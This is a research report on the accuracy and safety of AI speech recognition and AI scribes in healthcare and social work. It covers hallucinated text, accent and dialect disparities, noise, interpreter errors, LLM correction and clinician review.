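*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared Whisper's transcripts of people with and without aphasia. In a small share of recordings, Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences. This happened more often with speakers who had aphasia and in recordings with longer silences, as expected from the mechanism. Some of the invented passages described violence or made false claims about people. The study tested Whisper as it was in 2023, so its results are not error rates for current products.

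Many systems now run a program that detects speech and cuts out silences before the recogniser processes the audio. If it is set too strictly, it will also cut out a faint voice or a quiet "mm-hm", so tests of these systems should count missing answers as well as invented text.

More recent tests suggest that invented text is uncommon in transcripts of ordinary speech but hasn't disappeared. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, a 2025 study of dictated dental records, found that it was "not widespread" but appeared in the output of two systems, one of them Whisper. The study also found a more ordinary error that could be just as harmful, with "upper right canine" transcribed as "upper left canine". King's College London's *AI speech tools could revolutionise dental record keeping but caution is needed* reports that the best of the ten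 systems combined GPT-4o transcription with correction by a language model, but that these tools still aren't reliable enough to use without review. In the accent test by Draper and colleagues, the scribe's notes also contained very little invented content.

Neither of these tests can show whether current recognisers are safe for people with aphasia, because a dentist dictating a record rarely stops for ten seconds mid-sentence, and synthetic voices reading a script don't search for words. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, argue that people with speech disorders and psychiatric illnesses still bear a disproportionate share of the risk, and call for audits like the monitoring of medical devices after sale. A stroke service could usefully measure the number of invented words per hour of silence. A rate per spoken word would make a product look safe because most of its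 test speakers talk fluently.

### Home visits by nurses

In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested recognisers on real home visits by nurses from VNS Health, a large non-profit service in New York. The nurse and the patient each wore a small wireless microphone. The researchers recorded 35 Black and white patients but wrote reference transcripts for only ten of them, five Black and five white. They calculated a WER for each of these ten patients' 860 utterances.

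| Recogniser | Average WER | Median, white patients | Median, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 59% | 33% | 50% |
| Amazon, medical | 62% | 37% | 54% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 84% | 72% | 75% |

These rates are far higher than those for acted consultations. Professional transcribers had a WER of 14%, which the researchers considered too high for a reference transcript, so they had two research assistants with experience of home care produce it instead.

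Amazon's general recogniser had an average WER of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than eleven. The researchers say this was mainly because the software assigned correctly recognised words to the wrong speaker. If it puts a patient's "yes" in the nurse's line, the word counts as missing. Averaging over utterances also gives a one-word reply as much weight as a long answer.

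Both Amazon products had a median WER 17 percentage points higher for Black patients. The reported p-values, 0.016 and 0.0012, seem to treat the 860 utterances as independent, but each patient contributed about 86 of them. If the correlation between one patient's utterances is 0.1, the 860 provide only about as much information as 90 independent ones. An exact rank test comparing five people with five others can't give a p-value below 0.008, however large the difference. With so few patients, one or two with unusual voices could account for much of the gap.

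Even so, the gap is probably real. Zolnoori and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial recognisers made nearly twice as many errors with African American speakers as with white ones. Many Black Americans speak African American Vernacular English, which recognisers' training recordings tend to underrepresent. Some of its grammatical differences matter in a medical record. "It be hurting" means that something hurts regularly, so a recogniser that writes "it's hurting" turns a recurring pain into a current one. Amazon's general recogniser also wrote too few negative words, such as "no" and "not", mostly when transcribing Black patients.

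Recognition errors can also affect people directly. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* that these errors made African American users feel "othered". This matters most for automated telephone calls, where the patient notices each failure and has nobody else to talk to.

The medical version of Amazon's recogniser got 10 of 21 medical names wrong, compared with 13 for the general version, but did worse overall. The researchers think it did worse overall because it was trained on the speech of health professionals and not patients. A product labelled "medical" may therefore not be the better choice for recording patients at home.

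Ordinary home visits are probably even harder to transcribe. The researchers chose the longest recordings, with talkative patients and little background noise, and they accepted only patients who could talk to the nurse and consent without a caregiver's help. This excluded many people with dementia or severe aphasia. The patients' average age was 68, so the study is one of the few tests with older voices, but it didn't compare them with younger ones.

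For patients with suspected dementia, a service also has to decide whether leaving out hesitations and repetitions counts as an error, because they can be signs of cognitive decline. Amazon's general recogniser got fillers such as "um" wrong in 84 of the 146 utterances that contained them. If a patient asks the nurse the same question four times, a note that records it once omits the repetition, which a doctor would want to know about.

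### When a relative does the talking

A relative often gives most of the history when a patient has dementia. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, researchers asked clinicians why they corrected their AI scribes' drafts. Some drafts included symptoms that someone other than the patient had described, and one assigned a spouse's transplant to the patient. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss a chemotherapy order for a different patient, and the scribe included the discussion in the note.

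A scribe could also fail by ignoring everyone except the patient. If a man with dementia says he is eating well and his daughter says he has lost a stone since Christmas, the note should record both statements and who made each one.

A good test script includes sentences that are easy to assign to the wrong person. For example, a daughter might say, "Mum stopped her blood pressure tablets in March. I still take mine." The scribe passes if the note records that the mother has stopped her tablets, according to her daughter, and doesn't list the daughter's tablets.

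### Social work

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied AI transcription in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. It carried out 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, mostly with social workers who used the tools. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* (2026) reports some of the errors they described. One tool recorded that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had "at no point" talked about suicide. Another social worker often got "gibberish" from the transcription. Wrong names and a conversation about somebody's cat ended up in a child's file because nobody had proofread the draft properly.

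Interviews like these can show what kinds of error occur, but not how often they occur or which program caused them. The gibberish probably came from the speech recogniser, while the mention of suicidal thoughts could have come from a misheard phrase or from the language model.

None of these errors would affect a score based on drug names. A social work service needs its own list of critical details, such as who hurt whom, which child the speaker meant, and whether an allegation was first-hand. Errors in these details can influence a court's decision about a family, and the child may read the file decades later.

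Stephen Morgan, the head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway, said at a February 2026 CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, that a pilot of one tool, Magic Notes, had saved staff up to nine hours a week. The council requires staff to edit every note. Morgan also said the records were more accurate than before, but he based this on his service's experience rather than a test against recordings.

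The time savings depend partly on how carefully people check. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, writes that some social workers spent a few minutes reviewing a transcript or summary and others spent hours. One tool was in use in 85 local authorities last year, Parker adds, but buyers had no detailed comparison of different tools' accuracy. One manager in the study wanted to find out whether AI could let staff make two home visits a day instead of one, which would leave much less time for checking.

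### Ambulances and emergency calls

Emergency crews work in some of the hardest conditions for speech recognition. In *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025) tested six recognisers on 99 made-up German emergency dialogues read out by speech software. They added four kinds of noise at five volumes, so the speech ranged from 18 decibels louder than the noise to 2 decibels quieter. This gave 1,980 recordings and 11,880 transcripts.

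The researchers calculated a medical word error rate (mWER) as well as ordinary WER. The mWER counts only errors in words that closely match a dictionary of diagnoses, procedures and drugs. It would count an error if "salbutamol", an asthma drug, were transcribed as "salicylate". But the dictionary leaves out everyday phrases that matter to a dispatcher, such as "no pulse" and "short of breath". The researchers designed the measure for filling in structured reports, and they say that live triage may need a different one.

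The commercial Swiss product recapp did best on every measure. Among the freely available systems, Whisper v3 Turbo had the lowest mWER. Noise from crowded indoor spaces such as railway stations reduced accuracy the most, more than noise inside an ambulance, while background conversation had little effect.

RescueSpeech, the only recogniser adapted to rescue dialogues, was one of the two worst. Its developers had adapted an older version of Whisper with about 1.6 hours of speech. The developers of recapp started from the same version but used several thousand hours of Swiss and standard German. The products may differ in other ways, but before trusting a recogniser described as specialist, a buyer should ask how much speech its developers used to adapt it.

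The ranking of noises is useful, but real calls are likely to produce more errors because synthetic voices don't cry, shout over a siren or talk across each other. An ambulance service should also weight its results by where its crews work, since about 70% to 75% of Swiss emergencies outside hospital happen in private homes. The recogniser may perform worst at the railway station but still make most of its errors elsewhere.

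### Choosing the test conditions

A test of every combination of speaker and place quickly becomes too large. Six kinds of speaker in five kinds of place make 30 combinations. Showing an error rate below 5% in one combination takes 59 error-free consultations, so all 30 would need 1,770.

A cheaper approach starts with scripted recordings that change one thing at a time. The same volunteer reads the same script in a quiet room, then with the phone across the table, then with long pauses. A few dozen recordings should be enough to find which speaking or recording conditions cause the most transcription errors. The service can then use its real recordings to test those conditions, and any others that are very common among its own patients.

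| Condition | What to record | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Accents and dialects | Unscripted speech from the communities the service treats | Wrong drugs, lost "no" and "not" |
| Dysarthria and aphasia | Each condition separately, with its natural pauses | Missing answers, invented words per hour of silence |
| Dementia | Visits with a relative in the room | Facts credited to the wrong person |
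| Short replies | Yes-or-no questions answered "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" | Answers missing or reversed |
| Home visits | The phone or microphone staff really use, where they really put it | Names, and who said or did what |
| Emergencies | Crews talking in the vehicle and at the scene | Drug, dose, route, and phrases such as "no pulse" |

People who know the speakers should help write the reference transcripts. A speech therapist or a daughter may understand a sentence that a hired transcriber marks as unclear. If evaluators leave out everything the transcriber couldn't understand, they remove the most difficult speech from the test.

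When the results come in, the hospital should apply its limit to the worst group as well as the average.

### When to switch it off

CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, notes that some local authorities already set hard limits on where staff may use these tools. Elsayed recommends setting thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and using a human scribe or manual notes for patients whose speech or surroundings make recognition unreliable. The numbers below are one way to turn that advice into a rule, and a service should adjust them to its own limit.

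Suppose the limit is serious errors in 5% of draft notes, and the hospital has tested 60 consultations with people who have dysarthria:

| Drafts with a serious error | What to do for this group |
|---|---|
| 0 | Use the scribe with normal review |
| 1 to 6 | Use it only if someone checks the draft against the recording |
| 7 or more | Switch it off |

If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of no errors in 60 consultations would be about 5%, and the chance of seven or more would be about 3%. A result of one to six errors is inconclusive, so the extra check stays until there is more evidence. An untested group also belongs in the middle row.

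This rule suits small groups with a clear clinical need. If a product fails Black patients, the service should buy a different one rather than switch the scribe off for them. Black patients make up about 35% of home-care patients in New York, according to Zolnoori and colleagues, and they would lose any benefit the scribe brings.

Individuals within a group also vary widely, so a quick check at the start of a first visit is worthwhile. The clinician asks ten short questions, including what medicines the patient takes and a few yes-or-no questions, then checks the transcript. If two or more answers are missing or transcribed incorrectly, the clinician takes notes by hand.

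| Share of answers the recogniser usually gets wrong | Chance that the check switches it off |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 40% | 95% |

The check catches most of the patients for whom the recogniser is nearly useless, but it misses more than a third of those in the middle row, so it can't replace reviewing the draft. Tiredness or illness can also change a patient's speech, so the clinician should repeat the check when the patient sounds different.

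Whatever its test results, the scribe should be switched off if the patient or anyone else in the room objects, or if someone will act on the text before anybody can check it. In a moving ambulance, for example, the crew should confirm a drug dose aloud and record it themselves. epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026) advises clinicians to offer to turn the scribe off for sensitive topics and write those notes by hand, because its presence changes what patients tell them.

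The service should log each time the scribe is switched off and why. Otherwise the scribe's error rate will appear to improve as the patients it transcribes worst drop out of the figures.

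## Following an error from the recording to a decision

Many transcription errors never affect a patient. If a woman names her epilepsy drug twice and the recogniser gets it right once, the note may still be correct. Another error of the same size may end up in a prescription. To tell the two apart, someone has to follow each error from the recording into the note and then into what the clinician does next.

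### Changing only the audio

The usual experiment uses a clean recording of a conversation and a copy with added noise. The same recogniser transcribes both, and the same language model writes a note from each transcript with the same instructions and settings. Only the audio differs, so differences between the notes should come from the noise.

A third note, written from a correct transcript, helps to separate the recogniser's errors from the language model's:

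| The model writes the note from | Errors the note can contain |
|---|---|
| A correct transcript | The language model's own |
| The recogniser's transcript of the clean recording | Those, plus recognition errors in good conditions |
| The recogniser's transcript of the noisy recording | All of those, plus errors that the noise caused |

Suppose a false penicillin allergy appears only in the last note. The tester can correct the noisy transcript one error at a time and generate the note again after each correction. If restoring "no" before "allergies" makes the false allergy disappear, the missing "no" caused it.

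This works only if the note-writing program accepts text, but many scribes take only audio. A language model may also write different notes from the same transcript, so the tester should first run each transcript several times to see how much the notes vary.

### What noise did to 272 consultations

*Beyond WER* is the fullest experiment of this kind. The researchers added two kinds of noise to the 272 acted interviews in the Fareez collection: steady noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic, and people talking in the background. They set the doctor and patient 15, 10 or 5 decibels louder than the noise. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed every version, and Qwen3-235B, a large language model, turned each transcript into a structured note with one of three levels of urgency.

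To judge the notes, the researchers had GPT-5.2 list the clinical facts in the human transcripts, and physicians corrected the lists. GPT-5.2 then compared each note with its list and graded it from 1 to 5. Grades 1 and 2 counted as unsafe, meaning the note had at least one major error that could plausibly put the patient at greater risk, such as a missing warning sign or a wrong number.

With clean audio, WER was 16.54%, and 37 of the 272 notes (13.6%) were unsafe. The mildest steady noise raised WER by only 0.71 percentage points, to 17.25%, but the number of unsafe notes doubled to 74.

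| Recording | Conversations with a reversed finding | Urgency level same as with clean audio | Notes with a new false safety flag | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19.1% | | | 13.6% |
| Steady noise, 15 dB | 20.2% | 93.0% | 44.1% | 27.2% |
| Steady noise, 10 dB | 26.1% | 92.6% | 46.3% | 25.7% |
| Steady noise, 5 dB | 39.7% | 91.5% | 66.2% | 40.4% |
| Background speech, 15 dB | 34.9% | 91.9% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
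| Background speech, 10 dB | 37.5% | 91.5% | 83.5% | 78.7% |
| Background speech, 5 dB | 51.1% | about 82% | 92.3% | 91.5% |

Steady noise raised WER to at most 20.6%. Background speech raised it much more, to 30.0% at 10 decibels and 54.7% at 5, because Whisper added many words that neither the doctor nor the patient had said.

In steady noise, the urgency level stayed the same in more than nine out of ten conversations, so a service that monitored only the urgency level would have noticed very little. Background speech, however, made some patients look less urgent than they were. This happened in 6 conversations at 15 decibels, 9 at 10 and 21 at 5, excluding those already wrong with clean audio.

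The researchers give examples of how a few words can change a note:

| What the patient said | What the recogniser wrote | Likely effect on the note |
|---|---|---|
| Can walk 3 or 4 flights of stairs before feeling breathless | Three or four steps | Mild breathlessness looks severe |
| Intense pain for the last two hours | The last two days | A sudden problem looks less urgent |
| Doesn't see a larger circular rash | Sees one | The note records a possible sign of Lyme disease that the patient denied |
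| A dull ache in the right ankle | The same, plus a question about blood in the stool and "I take Metformin" | The note gains a diabetes drug and perhaps a bowel symptom |

The background voices came from a general speech collection, not from a clinic, so Whisper probably generated the question and the diabetes drug in the last example rather than transcribing them from the background.

### How far to trust the doubling

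Chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 37 to 74 unsafe notes, but the cause is less certain. The researchers point to reversed findings, such as the rash that the patient denied, but these can't account for all 37 additional unsafe notes. At the mildest steady noise, the number of conversations with a reversed finding rose only from 52 to 55. Wrong numbers and times may explain some of the increase.

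Another possible cause is that the language model writes a different note whenever its input changes, even if the change is harmless. For every 100 extra word errors, the notes contained about 273 new factual errors in the mildest steady noise but only 78 in the loudest. One misheard word can corrupt two or three facts, but the average one is unlikely to. The researchers used settings that should give the same note for the same transcript. However, they don't report a control that changed only something trivial, such as the punctuation, so we can't tell how many of the new errors came from misheard words.

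The count of false safety flags is especially vulnerable to this because it includes only flags that were absent with clean audio, so random variation can raise it but can never take it below zero. The unsafe rate is fairer, because the judge graded the clean and noisy notes the same way. However, GPT-5.2 both drafted the lists of facts and graded the notes, and the researchers don't report checking its grades against clinicians'.

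Adding noise by computer also leaves out how people behave in a noisy room. They raise their voices, move closer and repeat themselves, all of which should help the recogniser. On the other hand, the actors were healthy and spoke clearly on good connections. The experiment also used only one recogniser and one language model, and a commercial scribe may filter out background voices before transcribing.

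The experiment is therefore good evidence that WER can stay almost the same while notes become much less safe, but a hospital shouldn't expect 27% of its own notes to be unsafe. The researchers also didn't run Qwen on the human transcripts, so even the 13.6% for clean audio includes its errors as well as Whisper's.

### Making the software quote its evidence

The same researchers tried a remedy at the loudest noise level. The language model drafts the note and attaches a word-for-word quotation from the transcript to each entry that affects safety. The model then checks its draft and may only remove material. Finally, a simple program deletes any quotation that doesn't match the transcript exactly and blanks high-risk entries that have no quotation left.

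| Noise at 5 dB | Unsafe notes without the remedy | Unsafe notes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady noise | 40.4% | 33.5% |
| Background speech | 91.5% | 71.0% |

That's a useful improvement for software that needs no retraining, but most of the risk remained. Even with the remedy, unsafe notes were about two and a half times as common in steady noise as with clean audio and no remedy.

The remedy can't do much about recognition errors because it checks the note against the transcript, not the recording. If the recogniser drops "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash", the note can match the transcript exactly and still report the opposite of what the patient said. The check mostly removes entries that the language model added without support. It also leaves gaps, and a missing allergy can be as dangerous as an invented one. The researchers don't report what it does to notes from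 clean recordings, where it might remove more than it fixes.

Quotations would help more if each one linked to the audio. A clinician who could click on the sentence about the rash and hear two seconds of the recording would catch the missing "don't". The service would then have to keep the audio at least until the clinician signs the note.

### When the rest of the conversation corrects the error

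Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, skipped the audio and put errors directly into transcripts. This gives the tester exact control over which words are wrong. (A SOAP note is the standard clinical format, with sections for what the patient reports, what the clinician finds, the assessment and the plan.)

In the notes, 38.6% of the errors were corrected, often because the same information came up elsewhere in the conversation. Reversed negations and mix-ups between medical words that sound alike were more likely to reach the notes when nothing else in the conversation contradicted them.

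This is another reason for clinicians to repeat important answers aloud. If a doctor ends with "so you take clobazam, 10 milligrams twice a day, and you have no allergies", the most important details are recorded a second time, in a voice that the recogniser usually transcribes better than the patient's.

Real recognition errors may be harder to recover from than errors inserted for a test. A tester can put one wrong drug name into a transcript and leave the other mentions correct. But a recogniser that writes "clonazepam" for "clobazam" because clobazam is rare may do so every time, which makes the wrong drug look confirmed.

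The same study also shows why the recording matters when someone checks a note. Latif and colleagues compared notes from eight language models with clinicians' notes of the same conversations. Of the statements that first looked like additions, 92% were supported by the transcript. This is reassuring about the language models, but if the recogniser has written the wrong drug, checking the note against the transcript will not reveal the error.

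### When the interpreter makes the mistake

An error can also enter the conversation before any software processes it. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, 2026) reports a test of two commercial scribes on five scripted consultations in English and Spanish. Three Spanish-speaking medical students played the patient, the clinician and an interpreter, who made 20 deliberate mistakes. The scribes wrote notes from the recordings in August 2025.

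One scribe carried 11 of the 20 mistakes into its notes and the other carried 12. They carried over 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician. This is probably because the scribes relied mainly on the English, which was the original when the clinician spoke but the interpreter's version when the patient spoke.

| Original statement | Interpreter's version | What the scribes recorded |
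|---|---|---|
| Patient: the boy coughs at night and wheezes | He coughs at night | One recorded the wheezing, the other left it out |
| Patient: three months ago | More than three months ago | Both recorded more than three months |
| Clinician: any black stools or bright red blood? | Any bright red blood? (The patient says no) | Both recorded that the patient denied black stools |
| Clinician: two extra-strength Tylenol every six hours | Every four hours | Both recorded six hours |

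In the first example, one scribe must have used the Spanish, since the wheezing was never mentioned in English. A scribe that works in both languages could in principle catch an interpreter's mistakes by comparing the two versions and flagging any difference, but neither product did this reliably.

The third example is dangerous because black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding. The note rules out black stools, although nobody asked the patient about them in a language she understood. The researchers counted such cases as errors carried into the note. Without these cases, the totals would have been 9 and 11 out of 20.

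The researchers counted the Tylenol example as a success because the notes match what the doctor said, but the patient heard different instructions. Two 500 mg tablets every four hours come to 6 grams a day, well above the usual maximum of 4 grams. Anyone who reads the note later will think she received the right advice. Tests of interpreted visits should therefore also compare the note with what the patient heard.

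These percentages are very rough because they are based on only 20 mistakes in five scripts. Rabotin's team saw only the finished notes, so it couldn't tell whether the recogniser failed to transcribe the Spanish or the language model left it out.

### Repairing an error or hiding it

Language models can repair many recognition errors because they can predict what people are likely to say. Adedeji and colleagues' earlier study includes a transcript with "antisy means" for antihistamines and "fexopened" for fexofenadine, a hay fever drug. Both are nonsense, and in a conversation about allergies only one reading of each fits. In their later study, 68% to 79% of one recogniser's wrong medical terms were within a few letters of the right one, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fixed about two-thirds of these.

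A language model that corrects transcripts can replace obvious nonsense with a plausible error. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medical dictation. The speaker said "oxiconazole", an antifungal drug, and Whisper transcribed it as "oxyconosol". Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only the text, changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid. A clinician would probably have noticed the first error but might well have missed the second. When Gemini also had the recording, it gave the correct drug name.

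The researchers measured how often correction damaged a transcript that was already right. They had Gemini correct 284 dictated utterances, starting either from its own first draft or from Whisper's transcript:

| Transcript to correct | Correct ones damaged, text only | Correct ones damaged, with audio | Change in WER, text only | Change in WER, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's own | 12.8% | 2.3% | 0.9 points lower | 0.8 points lower |
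| Whisper's | 13.8% | 6.9% | Almost none | 1.5 points lower |

In the first row, text-only correction damaged about one in eight correct transcripts, including one where "loss of hair" became "loss of hearing". WER still improved, so a supplier could truthfully advertise that the correction makes transcripts more accurate.

Some of the damage was only in spelling, such as whether to join two words. The instructions for the two versions also differed, so the audio may not explain the whole difference. An open model that rarely changed anything showed no consistent pattern. Adding the audio also made Gemini miss a correction. It left "forxa" unchanged, whereas from the text alone it had correctly restored Forxiga, a diabetes drug.

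*AI_LectureNote* (2026) found both repairs and damage in transcripts from the same set of Korean-English medical lectures. Correction changed "Annihilation" back to "Inhalation" in a lecture on anthrax, but the output for a lecture on cancer drugs confused two classes of medicine.

Telling a language model to expect errors doesn't seem to help much. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) tested this with spoken questions in noise. Depending on the model, the effect of a warning on the share of exactly correct answers ranged from a drop of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.6. Recognition errors also reduced accuracy by a similar amount across the models, although some were much better than others at answering questions. A stronger language model may therefore not compensate much for a weak recogniser, since it can't recover a word that is no longer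 in the text.

Repair is safest when the error is obviously wrong and only one word could replace it. It is least safe when several real drugs would fit, or when the error makes sense, as "clonazepam" does. In either of these last two cases, writing "drug name unclear" in the note is better than guessing.

Many note-writing models make these repairs without marking them, so a hospital should test for them. It can put 20 garbled drug names into transcripts and count how often the note leaves the name blank, marks it as uncertain, restores the right drug or substitutes another. It should also keep the uncorrected transcript, because the corrected one no longer shows where the recogniser made errors.

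### Writing the note straight from the audio

Some models skip the transcript and write the note directly from the recording. In principle, they could use information that a transcript loses, such as a hesitation or a patient's laboured breathing. In the Korean study, giving a model direct access to the audio recovered part of the accuracy lost to recognition errors.

*The Beyond Transcription Challenge* (Chun, Garcia Perera and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition for such systems. Nine teams trained freely available models on synthetic consultations, and the rules barred passing any transcript between programs. The organisers tested the models on 600 more synthetic consultations and 275 acted ones, almost all from the Fareez collection. An LLM judge split each note into claims and checked them against a transcript of the consultation.

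On the acted consultations, the best system, from Tallinn University of Technology, had 0.30% unsupported claims. The untrained models the organisers used for comparison had 14.5% to 24.4%. Training on synthetic speech therefore carried over well to human voices, at least those of healthy actors.

The 0.30% rate is per claim, so the rate per note is higher. If a note contains 30 claims and the errors are independent, about 9% of notes would have at least one unsupported claim. The winning system's notes were also less complete, scoring 4.14 out of 5 for coverage, while two of the untrained models scored about 4.7. The reference notes for the acted consultations scored only 4.27. The same language model wrote these reference notes and the notes that the teams trained on, so the systems may have learned to leave out the same kinds of detail.

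The competition's official score was based on which medical concepts a note mentioned but ignored negation, so "denies chest pain" counted as chest pain. One team's system lost marks for correctly recording that patients didn't have certain symptoms. The LLM judge handled negation better, but its scores rose by 0.4 points on a five-point scale when the organisers ran it with different software. That increase is larger than the gap in faithfulness between the winning system and the reference notes.

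It isn't clear that leaving out the transcript makes notes better. *Bridging the Modality Gap in Long-Form Clinical Audio* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a concept score of 0.517 for its audio system and 0.286 for Whisper followed by a language model, and concludes that working directly from audio is considerably more effective. But the researchers trained the audio system on 1.4 million examples and describe no such training for the other system. Before training, the audio model scored 0.188, lower than the system that used a transcript. The comparison shows the value of training, and a fair test of leaving out the transcript would train both systems.

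Another entry shows how a note can look better while becoming less accurate. In *JYVA at BeTraC*, Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues (2026) restricted what an untrained model could write, mainly to stop it repeating itself. The share of notes with a valid structure rose from 47% to 98.5%, but the share with an unsupported number, such as an invented blood pressure, rose from 15% to 60%. Training and a redesigned system reduced the share with an unsupported number to 7.5%. The researchers used a simple automatic check for unsupported numbers, so the figures for those errors are approximate.

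Without a transcript, a clinician who doubts a word has to listen to the recording, and an investigator can't tell whether the model misheard the word or changed it while writing. For now, a direct system may be most useful as a check on an ordinary scribe. A hospital could run both and have someone check the recording wherever the two notes disagree about a drug, dose, allergy or diagnosis. This wouldn't catch errors that both systems make.

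### After the clinician signs

The editorial *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) calls scribes a "gateway technology" because what they record determines what later systems receive and act on. Suppose the doctor signs the note that says clonazepam. A receptionist or a program adds the drug to the patient's medication list, and the next referral letter copies the list. A hospital doctor then finds clonazepam in the note, the list and the letter, which seem to confirm each other even though all three entries come from one misheard word.

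The error can affect a different decision at each stage. A GP may renew the wrong prescription. A specialist may think that clobazam has never been tried and suggest starting it. A coding program may add the drug to data that researchers use later. None of them has the recording, and correcting the original note doesn't correct the copies. A service that finds a serious error therefore has to trace the copies.

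Where an error appears in a note also affects how much later readers trust it. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, a clinician on a telephone call said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The scribe's note described the rash in a physical examination section. A doctor who sees the patient a week later could reasonably compare the rash with that description and decide that it is getting better. The language model probably caused this error, since the description may have been accurate as the patient's own account.

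There is little direct evidence of how faulty drafts affect decisions. In an editorial, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite a study of Y-KNOT, a system that drafts clinical documents, including assessments of patients before an anaesthetic. Experts rated most of the drafts positively, but judged that about one in six assessments would have a negative effect on clinical decisions. This is worrying because anaesthetists rely on these assessments for information about allergies, medicines and earlier problems with anaesthesia. However, the figure is based on experts' opinions of the drafts rather than actual decisions, and Coiera and Fraile-Navarro do not say how many of the problems came from speech recognition.

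The editorial also raises a problem that accurate notes wouldn't solve. Deciding what to put in a note can make a doctor notice that the symptoms don't fit the diagnosis, and a doctor who only approves a draft may skip this step. Nobody has yet shown how often skipping it changes a decision, and doctors may also think more clearly if drafts leave them less tired.

### Harm to patients

The best-known proven case, the Juno case, involved human typists rather than speech recognition. A doctor in Alabama dictated a discharge summary for a woman with diabetes, and a transcription service typed 80 units of insulin instead of 8. Staff at her next facility relied on the summary and gave her the larger dose, and she died. In 2012 a jury awarded her family $140 million. The case shows that one wrong number in a transcribed document can kill a patient, but it does not show how often speech recognisers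 make such errors or how often staff catch them.

Most of the evidence on AI scribes does not show that they harmed patients. The randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues recorded one mild adverse event. British patients found the wrong drug in their records, apparently before the error did any damage, so these cases are closer to near misses. In *Beyond WER*, the risk from the unsafe notes is inferred, because the patients were actors and no clinician acted on the notes.

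In February 2026, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro called the safety of scribes an "outstanding and urgent unanswered question". They say so little evidence exists because regulators mostly don't demand safety studies, which leaves suppliers with little commercial reason to publish any.

Probably only a small fraction of transcription errors injure anyone, because other parts of the conversation correct some errors, and doctors, pharmacists and patients catch others. But a low number of reported injuries is weak evidence of safety, because a hospital may record an injury from a misheard drug name as an ordinary prescribing error. To prove that the recogniser caused the injury, an investigator needs the recording, the transcript, the draft, the signed note and a record of who acted on the note. The scribe may already have deleted the recording.

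## Catching errors once a system is in use

Several studies suggest that clinicians miss many errors when they review notes written by AI scribes. Suppliers and health services usually answer worries about these tools by saying that a clinician reviews every note before signing it, which is reassuring only if clinicians catch most of the errors. A service that relies on review therefore needs to make errors easier to spot and measure how many still get through.

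### What review requires

Clinicians check a draft against their memory of the visit. They need that memory most to catch omissions, because nothing in the draft shows what is missing. Using a scribe may weaken this memory, since taking notes helps people remember. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh reviewed 27 articles on scribes and found reports of clinicians who didn't recognise their own notes or didn't remember the patient at the next visit.

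Checking drafts also takes time. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other health care, cites simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At 20 consultations a day, that is an hour and a half of editing. Listening to every recording would add about two and a half hours if consultations averaged 7.6 minutes, as they did in Alberta. CHAI's benchmark for the time a scribe saves is about 0.9 minutes per appointment, so one extra minute of checking per note would cancel the saving.

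### How often reviewers catch errors

According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But in traditional dictation services, someone besides the doctor often checked the notes, whereas in a clinic with an AI scribe, usually only the clinician does. For example, professional transcriptionists had also worked on the documents studied in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018).

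Doctors did much worse in a simulation by Biro and colleagues. In the study, described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained planted errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to address the errors adequately, and the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

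These physicians caught only about 25% to 35% of the errors. In the earlier example of a health system with 22,000 faulty drafts a year, a catch rate of 30% would leave 15,400 faulty notes, compared with 2,200 at the 90% we assumed. The comparison is rough because the physicians were answering messages, not reviewing notes of a conversation they had just had, and they knew that no real patient would read the replies.

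Whether an error is caught can depend on who checks the draft. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from this draft removed the false statement, but the least experienced left it in. This is only one error, but junior doctors write many hospital notes.

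Some clinicians admit they don't check everything that AI writes for them. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for documents at least weekly. These regular users said they checked an average of 70% of the output line by line, although 64% had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who trusted the software more tended to check less (correlation −0.31). Most used ChatGPT rather than an AI scribe, and people may well overstate how carefully they check.

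### Why good drafts get less scrutiny

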